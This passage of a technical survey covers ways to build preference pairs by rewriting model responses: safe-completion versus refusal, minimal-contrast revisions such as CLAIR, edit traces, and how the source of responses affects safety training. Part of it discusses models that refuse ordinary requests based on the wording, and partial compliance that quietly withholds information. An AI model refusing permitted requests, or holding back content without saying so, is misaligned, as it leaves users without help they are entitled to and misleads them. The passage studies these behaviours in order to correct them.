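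A developer could also store separate labels for each pair, one preferring the refusal for safety and one preferring the original for helpfulness. The developer could then train a reward model on each set of labels and change the balance between them later without making new pairs. But the instruction to the editor determines only the label for the aspect it names, so a person or an AI judge would have to supply the other.

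### Safe answers that don't refuse

Answers that are both safe and useful make the conflict less frequent. Yuan and colleagues argue that training a model to refuse teaches it to judge the user's intent instead of its own output. In their example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed calculations for igniting a firework material when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information.

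Their alternative, safe-completion training, teaches the model to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with reasons and alternatives. To test it, they trained two models that differed only in this part of their training. People who compared the two on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. However, automated grading found a small increase in unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity, although the unsafe answers were generally less severe.

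These gains came from reinforcement learning under a written policy, with no rewritten pairs. Other work suggests how a rewriting program could aim for similar answers. For requests with safe and unsafe parts, the scoring guide in *SAVeR²* (2026) gives an answer points for responding to the safe part, explaining the risk in the unsafe part and offering a safe alternative. A rewriting guideline could use these criteria as definitions. *SHARD* (2026) rewrites the request instead, keeping what the user needs and changing the wording that could lead to a harmful answer. The birthday-card request might become a question about how to reach a former colleague through mutual friends. The answer could then be the preferred response to the original request.

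Refusals can also become more useful. In *RewardAnything* (2025), training under one written principle that ranked conflicting goals kept the refusal rate for unsafe content high, but more of the refusals offered empathy and alternatives. Bell and colleagues report a similar result for Reflect-Reasoning on adversarial prompts, where the refusal rate barely changed but refusals more often cited a principle, gave an explanation and suggested something else. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for more useful refusals without retraining, by adjusting the model's activations as it answers.

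Existing reward models may not capture this benefit. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people rated 3,840 responses to requests that could be innocent or malicious. Partial compliance, which gives general information without actionable detail, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. Yet the six reward models tested in the study undervalued it. Preference pairs that rank a selective removal above a blanket refusal would be a direct way to correct this.

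However, user reactions can't supply the safety label for such pairs, because participants liked full compliance best even when the scenario gave them a malicious motive. Partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is also deliberately vague and contains no statement that the model is holding anything back. An editor that imitated it could make an answer safer but less honest. The selective removal in the birthday-card example avoids this because the edited answer includes what the model advises against and why.

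## How much of the response an edit should change

In the birthday-card example, the blanket refusal replaced the whole answer. The selective removal replaced only the dangerous part and kept the useful advice, so the original and edited responses are close to a minimal contrast, a pair whose responses differ only in what makes one of them better.

The argument for minimal contrasts is that a preference label shows which response is better but not why. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that training will reinforce any difference between the two responses that helps lower the loss. Fewer irrelevant differences therefore mean fewer unintended habits for the model to learn. Huang and Goyal (2025) give an example in *DCRM*. They built pairs in which a response from Gemma 2 9B was always preferred to one from Mistral 7B.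 The Gemma responses contained more emojis, and models trained on the pairs also used more emojis.

RMBoost, by contrast, uses several aspects partly to make the second response "sufficiently distinct" from the first, which Shen and colleagues expect to keep the data diverse. But a dataset can be diverse even if the responses within each pair are nearly identical, because each pair can contain a different fault, such as a wrong year in one and a missing duration in another.

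A better argument for larger edits is that, in use, a reward model compares responses that a language model wrote independently, and these differ in many ways at once. Training on pairs that differ only in accuracy, with the same length and tone, doesn't bias the reward model towards long answers, but it also doesn't correct an existing bias towards them.

### CLAIR: revising a model's own answers

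D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested minimal contrasts with CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they wanted to improve, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4-turbo revised each answer. The revision became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one. In the terms used for RMBoost, every CLAIR pair is an upgrade.

The prompt gives GPT-4-turbo the role of a teacher who must "minimally improve" a student's answer so that it is clearer, more correct and more engaging. The teacher must copy everything that needs no correction and not mention that the new version is a revision. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that broke the format or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs.

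Three other datasets used the same prompts. In the first, GPT-4-turbo judged two answers from Llama. In the second, it judged answers from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. The third paired Llama's answer with one that GPT-4-turbo wrote from scratch, and the GPT-4-turbo answer was always labeled as preferred. This third dataset is an important control because GPT-4-turbo also wrote the chosen responses in CLAIR.

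The Jaccard similarity of two responses is the number of different words they share divided by the number that appear in either. Changing 1869 to 1879 in the Suez Canal answer gives 12 shared words out of 14, or 86%. The CLAIR pairs averaged 43.11%, against 24.35% for the unrevised GPT-4-turbo answers. If both responses in a pair use equally many different words, they share about 60% of those words in the CLAIR pairs and 39% in the others. The average CLAIR revision also differed from its original by 1,108 single-character changes, equivalent to roughly 180 words, so these edits are minimal only in comparison with the unrevised answers.

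### APO-zero and the results

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with several objectives, including DPO and a new one called APO-zero. Like DPO, APO-zero scores a response by how much more probable it has become since training began:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\big[\ln \pi(y) - \ln \pi_0(y)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the model in training, $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability under the model before training, and β is a constant. DPO only requires this score to grow more for the chosen response than for the rejected one, so it can lower the loss while making both less probable. APO-zero treats the two responses separately:

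$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = \sigma\big(r(y_l)\big) - \sigma\big(r(y_w)\big)$$

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, $y_w$ is the chosen response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. The first term pushes the rejected response's probability down, and the second pushes the chosen one's up. This suits CLAIR because GPT-4-turbo's revisions are usually better than what Llama would write. A related objective, APO-down, lowers both probabilities and is meant for data whose chosen responses are worse than the model's own.

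The main test was MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers, in two versions from June and August 2024. The table gives the gain in percentage points at the best of 18 checkpoints:

| Pairs | Jaccard similarity | June, APO-zero | June, DPO | August, APO-zero | August, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43.11 | +7.65 | +0.55 | +5.95 | +5.05 |
| Llama's answers, judged | 39.06 | +4.65 | +4.00 | +5.35 | +5.20 |
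| Other models' answers, judged | 18.05 | +0.80 | +1.10 | +4.65 | +4.30 |
| Unrevised GPT-4-turbo answers preferred | 24.35 | −1.70 | −5.00 | −4.85 | −3.10 |

The strongest evidence for minimal contrast comes from comparing two sets of chosen responses, both written by GPT-4-turbo. Llama improved when they were revisions of its own answers and got worse when they were written from scratch. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama only to imitate the fresh answers, without using the rejected ones, it gained 2.45 points in June and 5.05 in August. The fresh answers were therefore good enough to learn from, and the harm came from contrasting them with Llama's.

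CLAIR's lead over judged pairs is harder to attribute to similarity, because two answers from Llama already share nearly as many words as a CLAIR pair does (a Jaccard similarity of 39.06% against 43.11%). Much of the lead could instead come from GPT-4-turbo's own knowledge, which it can add when revising an answer but not when choosing between two of Llama's.

The lead is also fairly small. The June test had 988 questions, so a 3-point lead is about 30 questions, and about 18 of those came from one component, TriviaQA. On the August questions the lead was only 0.6 points. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score inflates every figure, although revisions also led on the average over all checkpoints. With DPO, judged pairs did better in both versions of the test.

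Training on judged pairs also gave the largest gain on AlpacaEval, 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for revisions trained with APO-zero. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare responses and corrects for their length. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers, and they doubt that AlpacaEval's correction works for models whose answers are consistently long. Both benchmarks test chat models, and the study did not train a reward model.

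### A revision that corrects a count and praises Paris

The paper's example shows how much a "minimal" revision can change. A user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant the example "A restaurant in Paris" is to the table. Llama's answer gives the number in Paris as two in one line and three in the next. GPT-4-turbo corrects the first count, which removes the contradiction.

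The rewrite also adds that Paris has an "iconic status as a culinary capital", which is not in the table, repeats that the city is significant, gives the share as 60%, and removes a closing question to the user. Changing one number would have been enough to create a minimal contrast in accuracy. A model trained on this pair can lower its loss by learning either to count or to praise Paris.

GPT-4-turbo was arguably following the prompt when it added the praise, since the prompt asked for a more engaging answer as well as a more correct one. Asking an editor to improve several aspects conflicts with asking it to change little, because each aspect gives it another reason to add something. A developer who wants small edits would do better to name one aspect at a time.

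### When the responses are too similar

Very similar responses can cause a different problem in DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studied cases in which the chosen response becomes less probable during training. The rejected response's probability falls even further, so the loss still improves, but the probability that both lose must go to other responses. When a model was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer some refusals to other responses lowered its refusal rate on unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%.

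Razin and colleagues link the effect to similarity between the two responses in the model's internal representations. Removing the pairs whose responses were most similar by this measure largely prevented the loss of refusals. High similarity might explain why CLAIR gained so little with DPO in June, and why APO-zero, which explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, did so much better. But they didn't test CLAIR data, and the explanation fits the August result poorly, since DPO gained 5.05 points there.

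A reward model assigns scores instead of probabilities to responses, so it can't fail in this way. It has a related weakness, which Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyse in *When Distance Distracts*. If $\mathbf{h}$ is the internal representation from which the model computes a response's score, and $p$ is the probability that it gives to the labelled preference, the size of the gradient for the last layer under the Bradley-Terry loss is

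$$(1-p)\,\lVert \mathbf{h}_w - \mathbf{h}_l \rVert$$

The first factor is the model's error on the pair, and the second is the distance between the two representations. Whatever the representations share cancels out. This is the argument for minimal contrast in mathematical form. But if almost everything cancels, the model learns very little from the pair.

Suppose a reward model scores the Suez Canal answer with the wrong year one point above the correct one, and makes the same one-point error on a pair consisting of a refusal and a harmful answer. In both cases $1-p$ is 0.73. If the distances between the representations are 2 for the first pair and 20 for the second, the gradients are 1.46 and 14.6, so the pair about the year has a tenth of the influence although the model is equally wrong about both. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in RewardBench, where the reasoning pairs, many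 of which differ in a single error, had the closest representations and produced the weakest updates.

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the recent average distance divided by the pair's own distance. With an average of 10, the weights in the example are 5 and 0.5, and both gradients become 7.3. Xie and colleagues trained reward models from two base models on two datasets of 80,000 pairs each. NormBT improved accuracy consistently, with gains of more than 5% on the reasoning section of RewardBench. Neither dataset came from a rewriting program designed to produce minimal contrasts. On data from such a program, NormBT would also give more weight to failed edits, because a small edit that improved nothing has a short distance and a wrong or meaningless label.

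### Useful differences as a share of all differences

"Contrast" can refer to how much two responses differ in quality or to how little they differ in other ways, and these can vary separately. *Olmo 3* cites D'Oosterlinck and colleagues in support of "high contrast" pairs, but its developers increased the difference in quality without trying to reduce the other differences. They had found that both responses in their judged pairs were too good to differ meaningfully, so they lowered the quality of the rejected ones. The resulting pairs did much better than the preference data for the previous Olmo model.

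Huang and Goyal combine the two properties in one ratio:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(m) - 0.5}{e + q + 1}$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the scores that an existing reward model gives the two responses, $e$ is the number of words or word fragments that would have to change to turn one into the other, and $q$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the model before training. The numerator stands for wanted differences and the denominator for all differences. If we ignore $q$, an edit that changes only the year in the Suez Canal answer has a denominator of 2, and one that also changes 40 other words has a denominator of 42. The second edit's ratio is therefore 21 times lower if the score difference is the same.

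Across many small chat models trained with DPO, the ratio's correlation with improvement on AlpacaEval was 0.59, compared with −0.51 for edit distance alone and 0.43 for the score difference alone. Similarity and quality difference both seem to matter, though the ratio predicts improvement only moderately well. The ratio also depends on the reward model that supplies $m$. If that model gives enthusiastic prose higher scores, the praise of Paris counts as a wanted difference.

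A developer can use the ratio without rewriting responses. Huang and Goyal sampled several responses to each prompt and selected the pair with the highest ratio, instead of the usual pairing of the best and worst responses. The responses in the selected pairs were more alike, and models trained on these pairs scored higher.

### Whether models can edit minimally when told to

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares edits by people and by models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from general revision to "minimal" edits or grammar corrections only.

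They then converted each draft into a point in a space where nearby points have similar meanings. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in various directions. The models' revisions moved them much further, mostly in one direction, and into a region where no human essay lay. The shifts remained large even when the models were told to make minimal edits. They still used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students usually changed their use of any part of speech by less than 5%.

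Some of the movement may have been justified, because the expert's comments called for changes to arguments and evidence, and students may have done less than the comments asked. But one of the grammar corrections can't be justified this way. A student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America is not ready for them. Claude Haiku's version says the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concludes that America is not ready.

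Edits that alter most responses in the same way harm preference data more than scattered changes of the same size. Scattered changes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but a shift towards formal, adjective-heavy prose would appear in most upgrades and so look like part of what makes a response better.

In code, researchers can know exactly how small an edit could have been. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 working programs, so the minimal repair was to undo them. Half of these repairs change a single token. For one program that needed a one-line fix, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Both its version and the minimal repair passed every test.

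The excess is the fraction of the program that the model changed minus the fraction that the minimal repair changes. Across frontier models, it averaged 0.195. Adding a request to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced it to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 points. The effect varied widely. The excess for GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting fell from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made small edits with or without the request. Neither larger models nor more reasoning reliably reduced the excess.

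RMBoost's prompts contain no request to keep edits small, so adding one would be an easy improvement. It probably wouldn't be enough on its own. In prose, nobody can calculate how much of an edit was unnecessary, because there is usually no single minimal edit to compare it with.

### Training models to edit as people do

Further training can make edits smaller. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced the excess to 0.050 on kinds of bugs absent from the training data, and 78.2% of repairs succeeded. Supervised training on examples of minimal repairs generalised poorly to new kinds of bugs. *PAFT* (2026) reports better results from a modified form of supervised training that teaches the model to copy by default wherever the buggy and corrected programs match.

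Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, did something similar for prose. Their model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, edits rude or unclear arguments from online discussions. It receives a reward for making the argument more appropriate and another for edits that pass three checks:

- The edited sentence must stay close to the original in meaning. The threshold is one that 99% of human edits in a large collection of revisions meet.
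- The edit must not make the sentence less fluent.
- The sequence of kept, deleted, added and replaced words must resemble the sequences in human edits.

Training raised the share of edits that passed all three checks from 54.3% to 66.9%. However, the version with all three checks made only 42.2% of arguments appropriate, according to an automatic classifier, compared with 89.8% for a version trained only to make them appropriate. In preference data, more cautious edits meant to improve responses would leave more of them without a clear improvement, making the labels less reliable.

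Ziegenbein and colleagues also ran the restricted model repeatedly on its own output. Each edit stayed close to the sentence it replaced, but after 11 rounds the arguments had drifted far from their original meaning. Human raters still ranked the eleventh version first for overall quality 82% of the time. People who see only the finished texts may therefore prefer the larger change, even if the smaller one would make a cleaner training pair.

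### Edits made by people

People can also make the edits themselves. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, describe a dataset from NVIDIA in which annotators wrote feedback on models' responses and a separate group edited the responses to address it. It contains 14,461 edited responses. (A companion dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, has human preference labels for pairs of model responses, but no edits.)

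The editors mostly kept responses about the same length. On average, responses to general questions grew by 34 characters from about 1,700, and those on science and mathematics shrank slightly. Code responses grew by an average of 782 characters, probably because editors added comments and handled more cases. Individual edits varied by hundreds of characters in both directions.

The researchers left out responses that most annotators rated perfectly helpful, because they had no room for meaningful improvement, and those that most rated not helpful at all, because they needed a complete rewrite. The same limit applies to minimal contrasts from a language model, since a small upgrade is possible only if the original is already mostly right.

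NVIDIA's experiments also suggest that the feedback influences the size of an edit. When Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B edited its own responses using feedback it had written itself, their average length rose from 2,200 to 3,587 characters, compared with only 2,321 when it used feedback from a model trained on the human comments. Nemotron's feedback was four to five times as long as the trained model's and often included requests for more detail.

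A model trained to imitate the human edits had the opposite fault. It returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback pointed to clear problems. The researchers suspect that the model learned copying as a shortcut, because human editors keep most of the original words. To correct this, they trained a reward model on 3,274 good human edits, each paired with the unchanged original and with a bad edit, in which the annotator had followed a personal opinion instead of the feedback. After reinforcement learning with this reward model, the editor no longer returned responses unchanged.

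## Shallow rewrites and what a reward model learns from them

A pair is more likely to be useful if the edit changed the substance of the response, meaning the facts, reasoning and advice that a reader can take from it. The size of the edit is a poor guide, because changing one digit can make the Suez Canal answer wrong, while rephrasing the whole sentence can leave its content unchanged. A shallow rewrite changes only surface features such as length, formatting or word choice, as the added warning does in the birthday-card example. One test for a shallow rewrite is whether a careful reader would know and do the same things after reading either version.

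If a rewrite doesn't change the quality of a response, the preference label is arbitrary. Even when rewrites do change the substance, quality may always change together with a surface feature, so a reward model can learn that feature instead of quality. The edits may also leave traces, so that the reward model learns to tell edited text from original text.

### Arbitrary labels

Suppose an editing program has to improve the sentence "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after about ten years of construction." It writes, "The Suez Canal officially opened in November 1869, following approximately one decade of construction." The reader learns nothing new from the rewrite, but the program marks it as better.

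An editor tends to make the same changes across responses, so labels from shallow rewrites can teach a reward model to favour formal prose or empty hedging. Whether they do also depends on the degradations. If the editor makes both upgrades and degradations more formal, the preferred response is the more formal one in upgrade pairs and the less formal one in degradation pairs, so formality doesn't predict the label when there are equal numbers of each. If it makes upgrades more formal and degradations more casual, every shallow rewrite adds to the bias towards formality.

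### When a better answer is also longer

A reward model could rank the Suez Canal upgrade above the original just by counting words. This case is hard because the exact dates make the upgrade both longer and more complete. Cutting it to the original's 13 words would remove the length difference, but probably also the information that made it better. These pairs also don't show whether a reward model has learned to value completeness or length.

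A different pair can help to distinguish the two. "The Suez Canal, which many large ships use today, opened in November 1869" has 13 words, like the original, but omits the duration. A reward model that scores the original higher can't be relying on length. A harder test is a longer answer that is still incomplete: "The magnificent Suez Canal, which many large ships from all over the world still use today, opened in November 1869." It has 20 words, so a word counter would prefer it to the original, although it answers only half of the question. (Crome, the method of Srivastava and colleagues, adds pairs with a similar purpose to the training data.)

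To measure how often the better response was longer in their data, Shen and colleagues divided the length of the preferred response by that of the rejected one. For the Suez Canal pairs, this ratio is 1.77 for the upgrade, 1.86 for the degradation in completeness and 1 for the degradation in accuracy. On QA Feedback, the most common ratio was above 1 for both RMBoost and RLCD. RMBoost's distribution was closer than RLCD's to that of the human-labelled pairs, which Shen and colleagues think partly explains RMBoost's success.

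A ratio above 1 isn't necessarily a fault on this dataset. The guideline for QA Feedback calls for supporting information as well as the answer, so better responses should often be longer. But matching the human-labelled data doesn't show that the extra length is useful, because people may also favour length for its own sake. If they do, a reward model with the same bias would score well on human-labelled test pairs. Calculating the ratio separately for pairs about accuracy, where length should matter little, would be more informative, but RMBoost's data doesn't identify those pairs.

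### Edit traces

Suppose an editor that has to make the original answer less accurate also tends to add scenery. It writes, "The Suez Canal, with palm trees along its banks, opened in November 1879, after about ten years of construction." If most of its degradations contain such scenery, the scenery is an edit trace that lets a reward model identify the rejected response without checking the date.

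In use, the reward model will score ordinary responses that no editor has changed. An answer with the wrong year and no palm trees could then score as high as the correct one. A preference for length causes a different problem, because ordinary responses do differ in length and the preference continues to influence their scores.

How well a trace of editing predicts the preference label depends on the mix of upgrades and degradations. In a dataset that contains only degradations, the edited response is always the rejected one, so a reward model that could detect editing would rank every training pair correctly. With equal numbers of upgrades and degradations, detecting editing would rank only half the pairs correctly. Traces that differ by direction, such as praise in upgrades and scenery in degradations, would still predict the label. RMBoost has some protection because it can request edits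 in both directions, but CLAIR has none because its edited response is always the chosen one.

When ByteDance Seed developed Seed1.5-VL, a model that works with images, video and text, it decided against making preference pairs by deliberately adding errors to responses. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) justifies this by arguing that reward models learn the patterns that distinguish edited responses from originals and then generalise poorly. It bases this claim on three earlier studies, not on an experiment of its own.

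ByteDance Seed instead sampled several responses to questions with known answers. Other models checked whether each response was correct and followed a required format. Correct responses in the right format ranked highest, followed by incorrect ones in the right format, and then incorrect ones in the wrong format. No response was an edit of another, so the reward model had no traces of editing to learn.

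When a correct, well-formatted response is paired with an incorrect, badly formatted one, a reward model could still rank them by format alone. The middle group helps prevent this because its responses differ from the best ones in correctness but not in format.

### Judging answers about a picture without the picture

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence on traces among the studies that ByteDance Seed cites. It examines reward models that score answers about images. These models allow an unusually direct test, because one that ranks the answers correctly without the image must be using cues in the text.

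They trained a reward model on each of three datasets. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., 2024) describes how each was made. For POVID, GPT-4V inserted mistakes, such as wrong attributes or relationships between objects, into 17,000 existing answers, and the originals became the chosen responses. For RLHF-V, people corrected mistakes in models' answers, and the corrected versions became the chosen responses. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V ranked unedited answers from 12 models.

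The table shows the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly on held-out data from its own dataset:

| Dataset | Source of the preference | With images | Images removed for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| POVID | Inserted mistakes | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| RLHF-V | Human corrections | 87.0 | 84.3 |
| VLFeedback | Ranked answers | 87.1 | 82.5 |

The POVID model was almost perfectly accurate without the images. On one of the other datasets, its accuracy fell to 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing.

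Li and colleagues trace part of this to the editor, which often added descriptive details irrelevant to the question when it inserted a mistake. The reward model came to associate such details with bad answers. In one example, slightly rewording both responses made the reward model prefer the wrong one.

Length explains only part of the shortcut. The chosen response was longer in 31.5% of POVID pairs, which is consistent with the editor tending to add material. But when Li and colleagues selected test pairs with chosen and rejected responses of similar length, reward models trained without images still performed nearly as well, so balancing length is not enough to remove the trace that editing leaves.

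Hiding the images also made little difference to the results for VLFeedback, although it contains no edited responses. Some of the textual cues that a reward model picks up may be legitimate, since a muddled or evasive answer is often worse whatever the image contains. POVID stands out because the reward model trained on it had near-perfect accuracy without images, but its accuracy collapsed on other data. The collapse may have a second cause, because all the chosen responses in POVID came from one supervised dataset and the reward model had little experience of other kinds of answers.

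The shortcut also affected best-of-N selection, though not consistently. Li and colleagues had a model write 64 answers to each question and used the reward models to choose one. On LLaVA-Bench, a test of helpfulness, answers chosen by the POVID reward model scored 69.6, compared with 73.3 for the answering model's unselected answers. On two other tests, the chosen answers were better than the unselected ones.

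Li and colleagues reduced the problem by changing the weight of each pair during training. Alongside the main reward model, they trained a second one that never received the images. If $L$ is the main model's loss on a pair and $L_t$ is the text-only model's loss, the weight is

$$w = \frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

Suppose the main model has a loss of 0.31 on each of two pairs. The text-only model has a loss of 0.05 on the first and 1.31 on the second, which it gets wrong. The weights are then 0.14 and 0.81, so the second pair, which requires the image, counts almost six times as much. This method raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on a model's own dataset fell only from an average of 91.4% to 90.2%.

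A text-only dataset has no image to remove, but a developer could hide something else needed to judge the answer, such as the Wikipedia passages in QA Feedback. This test would be less conclusive, because the reward model may have already learned the relevant facts in training, such as when the Suez Canal opened.

### Deliberate errors in DPO

Amirloo and colleagues, whom ByteDance Seed also cites, got better results using deliberate errors in DPO. They trained LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on 5,000 POVID pairs. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, rose from 86.40 to 88.18. Its LLaVA-Bench score also rose slightly.

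They also made a dataset that pairs highly ranked answers from VLFeedback, as the chosen responses, with corrupted answers as the rejected ones. Training on 5,000 of these pairs gave a POPE score of 87.52, while training on all 80,000 original VLFeedback pairs lowered it to 81.84. The larger dataset scored slightly higher on LLaVA-Bench, 90.75 to 88.64.

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues, because DPO and reward modelling use the pairs differently. DPO can make a model less likely to invent objects even if part of the training only teaches it to avoid the editor's habits. A reward model has to rank responses that don't contain those habits, so learning about the errors themselves matters more. ByteDance Seed's caution is therefore well supported for reward models, but it would be a mistake to extend it to every use of deliberate errors.

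### Pairs from different models

Two responses can also carry traces of their source without any editing. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how the source of the responses affects safety training in *More is Less*. None of their pairs are rewrites, and they trained language models with DPO instead of training a reward model. But when a stronger model revises a response, the original and the revision also have different writers, so a similar problem could arise.

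They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, after supervised training on both general and safety data. For each, they made preference pairs in several ways from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts. After DPO, they tested the models with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and an attack counted as successful if the answer scored 5. These are the average success rates across the six models, so lower is better:

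| Chosen response | Rejected response | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own, by reward score | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models, by reward score | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% |
| Preferred by people in the original dataset | Rejected by people | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of six similar-sized models, by reward score | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% |
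| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53.8% |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 54.8% |
| Preferred by people in the original dataset | The model's own | 56.5% |

On general tests of knowledge and reasoning, all the methods gave similar results. The damage was specific to safety.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the models were learning superficial differences between the writers. When the chosen response came from GPT-4o and the rejected one from the model itself, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. A simple linear classifier could also separate the two sets of responses almost perfectly. When both responses came from the model itself, the classifier's scores overlapped much more and the loss fell gradually. Across all the datasets, models were safest when trained on pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Those trained on pairs that were very hard to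 separate were less safe, perhaps because the labels contained little information about safety.

They then looked for the superficial cue, using pairs that combined a human-preferred response with one of the model's own. The attack success rate with these pairs was 51%. Matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses lowered it only to 49%. Removing formatting artefacts, such as speaker names and list symbols, raised it to 60%. Keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. Each rate came from 100 test responses, so all three changes could be due to chance. The controls therefore did not reveal what the models had learned or show that removing it would make them safer.

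Label noise could explain part of the result. The three worst methods always treated the model's own response as the rejected one, without having a person or reward model compare it with the chosen response. The models had already received some safety training, so some of these rejected responses were probably refusals or other safe answers. Training against them could make a model less safe even if it learned nothing about style. In the four better methods, people or a reward model compared the responses.

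Comparing the model's own responses with the two pools is therefore the cleaner test of mixing sources, because a reward model chose the pairs in all three. The gap here is much smaller. By GPT-4o's ratings, 14.3% of attacks succeeded with the model's own responses and 22.2% with the larger pool. But when Wang and colleagues counted successful attacks by keywords instead, the larger pool did better, at 36.3% against 54.2%. Keyword counts are crude, since a safe answer need not contain a stock refusal, but the disagreement makes the benefit of a single source less certain.

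The linear classifier is still a useful check on a set of rewrites. Before training a reward model, a developer could test whether it can pick out the preferred responses without the prompts. Near-perfect accuracy would be a reason to look for traces, but it wouldn't prove that they exist, because obviously incoherent degradations would be easy to separate too.

### Measuring what a rewrite changed

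Some failed edits are easy to detect automatically. When Amirloo and colleagues generated flawed answers with their own method, a program converted each new answer and the original into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and tried again if their similarity was above 0.97. A check like this could catch the more formal version of the Suez Canal answer. But it would probably also reject the version that changes 1869 to 1879, which is a good minimal contrast. It also can't detect off-target changes, where the editor alters something it wasn't asked to change.

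*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to find out what existing reward models reward, by estimating the effect of one attribute on the score even when rewriting a response also changes other attributes. Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute, such as completeness, can mislead. The complete responses may also have fewer typos, and the comparison would attribute the effect of both to completeness. Asking an editor to add or remove the attribute doesn't solve the problem, because an editor often fixes typos without being asked.

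RATE has the editor rewrite the response twice, first to reverse the attribute and then to restore it. It compares the scores of the two rewrites and ignores the original's score, so both texts in the comparison have been through the editor.

Let $R(x, y)$ be the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite that sets the attribute to $w$, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a response that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is

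$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 0), 1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 0)\big)$$

For a response that lacks it, the estimate is

$$\delta = R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(y, 1)\big) - R\big(x, \mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y, 1), 0)\big)$$

The average over all responses estimates the overall effect. The averages for the two groups can also be informative separately, because removing a quality from good responses may change the score by a different amount than adding it to poor ones.

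Here is an example with invented scores. The attribute is completeness, and the original contains careless typing:

| Version | Text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the suez canal opend in november 1869, after about ten years of construction | 2.0 |
| First rewrite, incomplete | The Suez Canal opened in November 1869. | 1.8 |
| Second rewrite, complete | The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after about ten years of construction. | 2.6 |

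The two rewrites are equally tidy, so the difference between them, 0.8, is the value of completeness. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives only 0.2, because the editor also corrected the typing, which added 0.6 and hid most of the loss.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose the careless original is the incomplete version, with a score of 1.2. The editor completes it and corrects the typing, which raises the score to 2.6. Measured from this rewrite alone, completeness appears to be worth 1.4. A second rewrite that removes the duration lowers the score to 1.8, so the difference between the two rewrites is 0.8, as before.

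An example from Reber and colleagues shows the same pattern with real scores. A forum answer about video games originally had no capital letters. GPT-4o made it longer and tidier, and its score rose from 0.117 to 0.155. When GPT-4o shortened it again, the score fell only to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with a single rewrite, but only 0.007 with RATE.

### How well RATE works

To test RATE, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter to a reward model: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos only to the reviews that did. In one case, the original scored −7.6, and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a single rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly gives 0. Across the dataset, the error of the single-rewrite method grew as they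 added more typos, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

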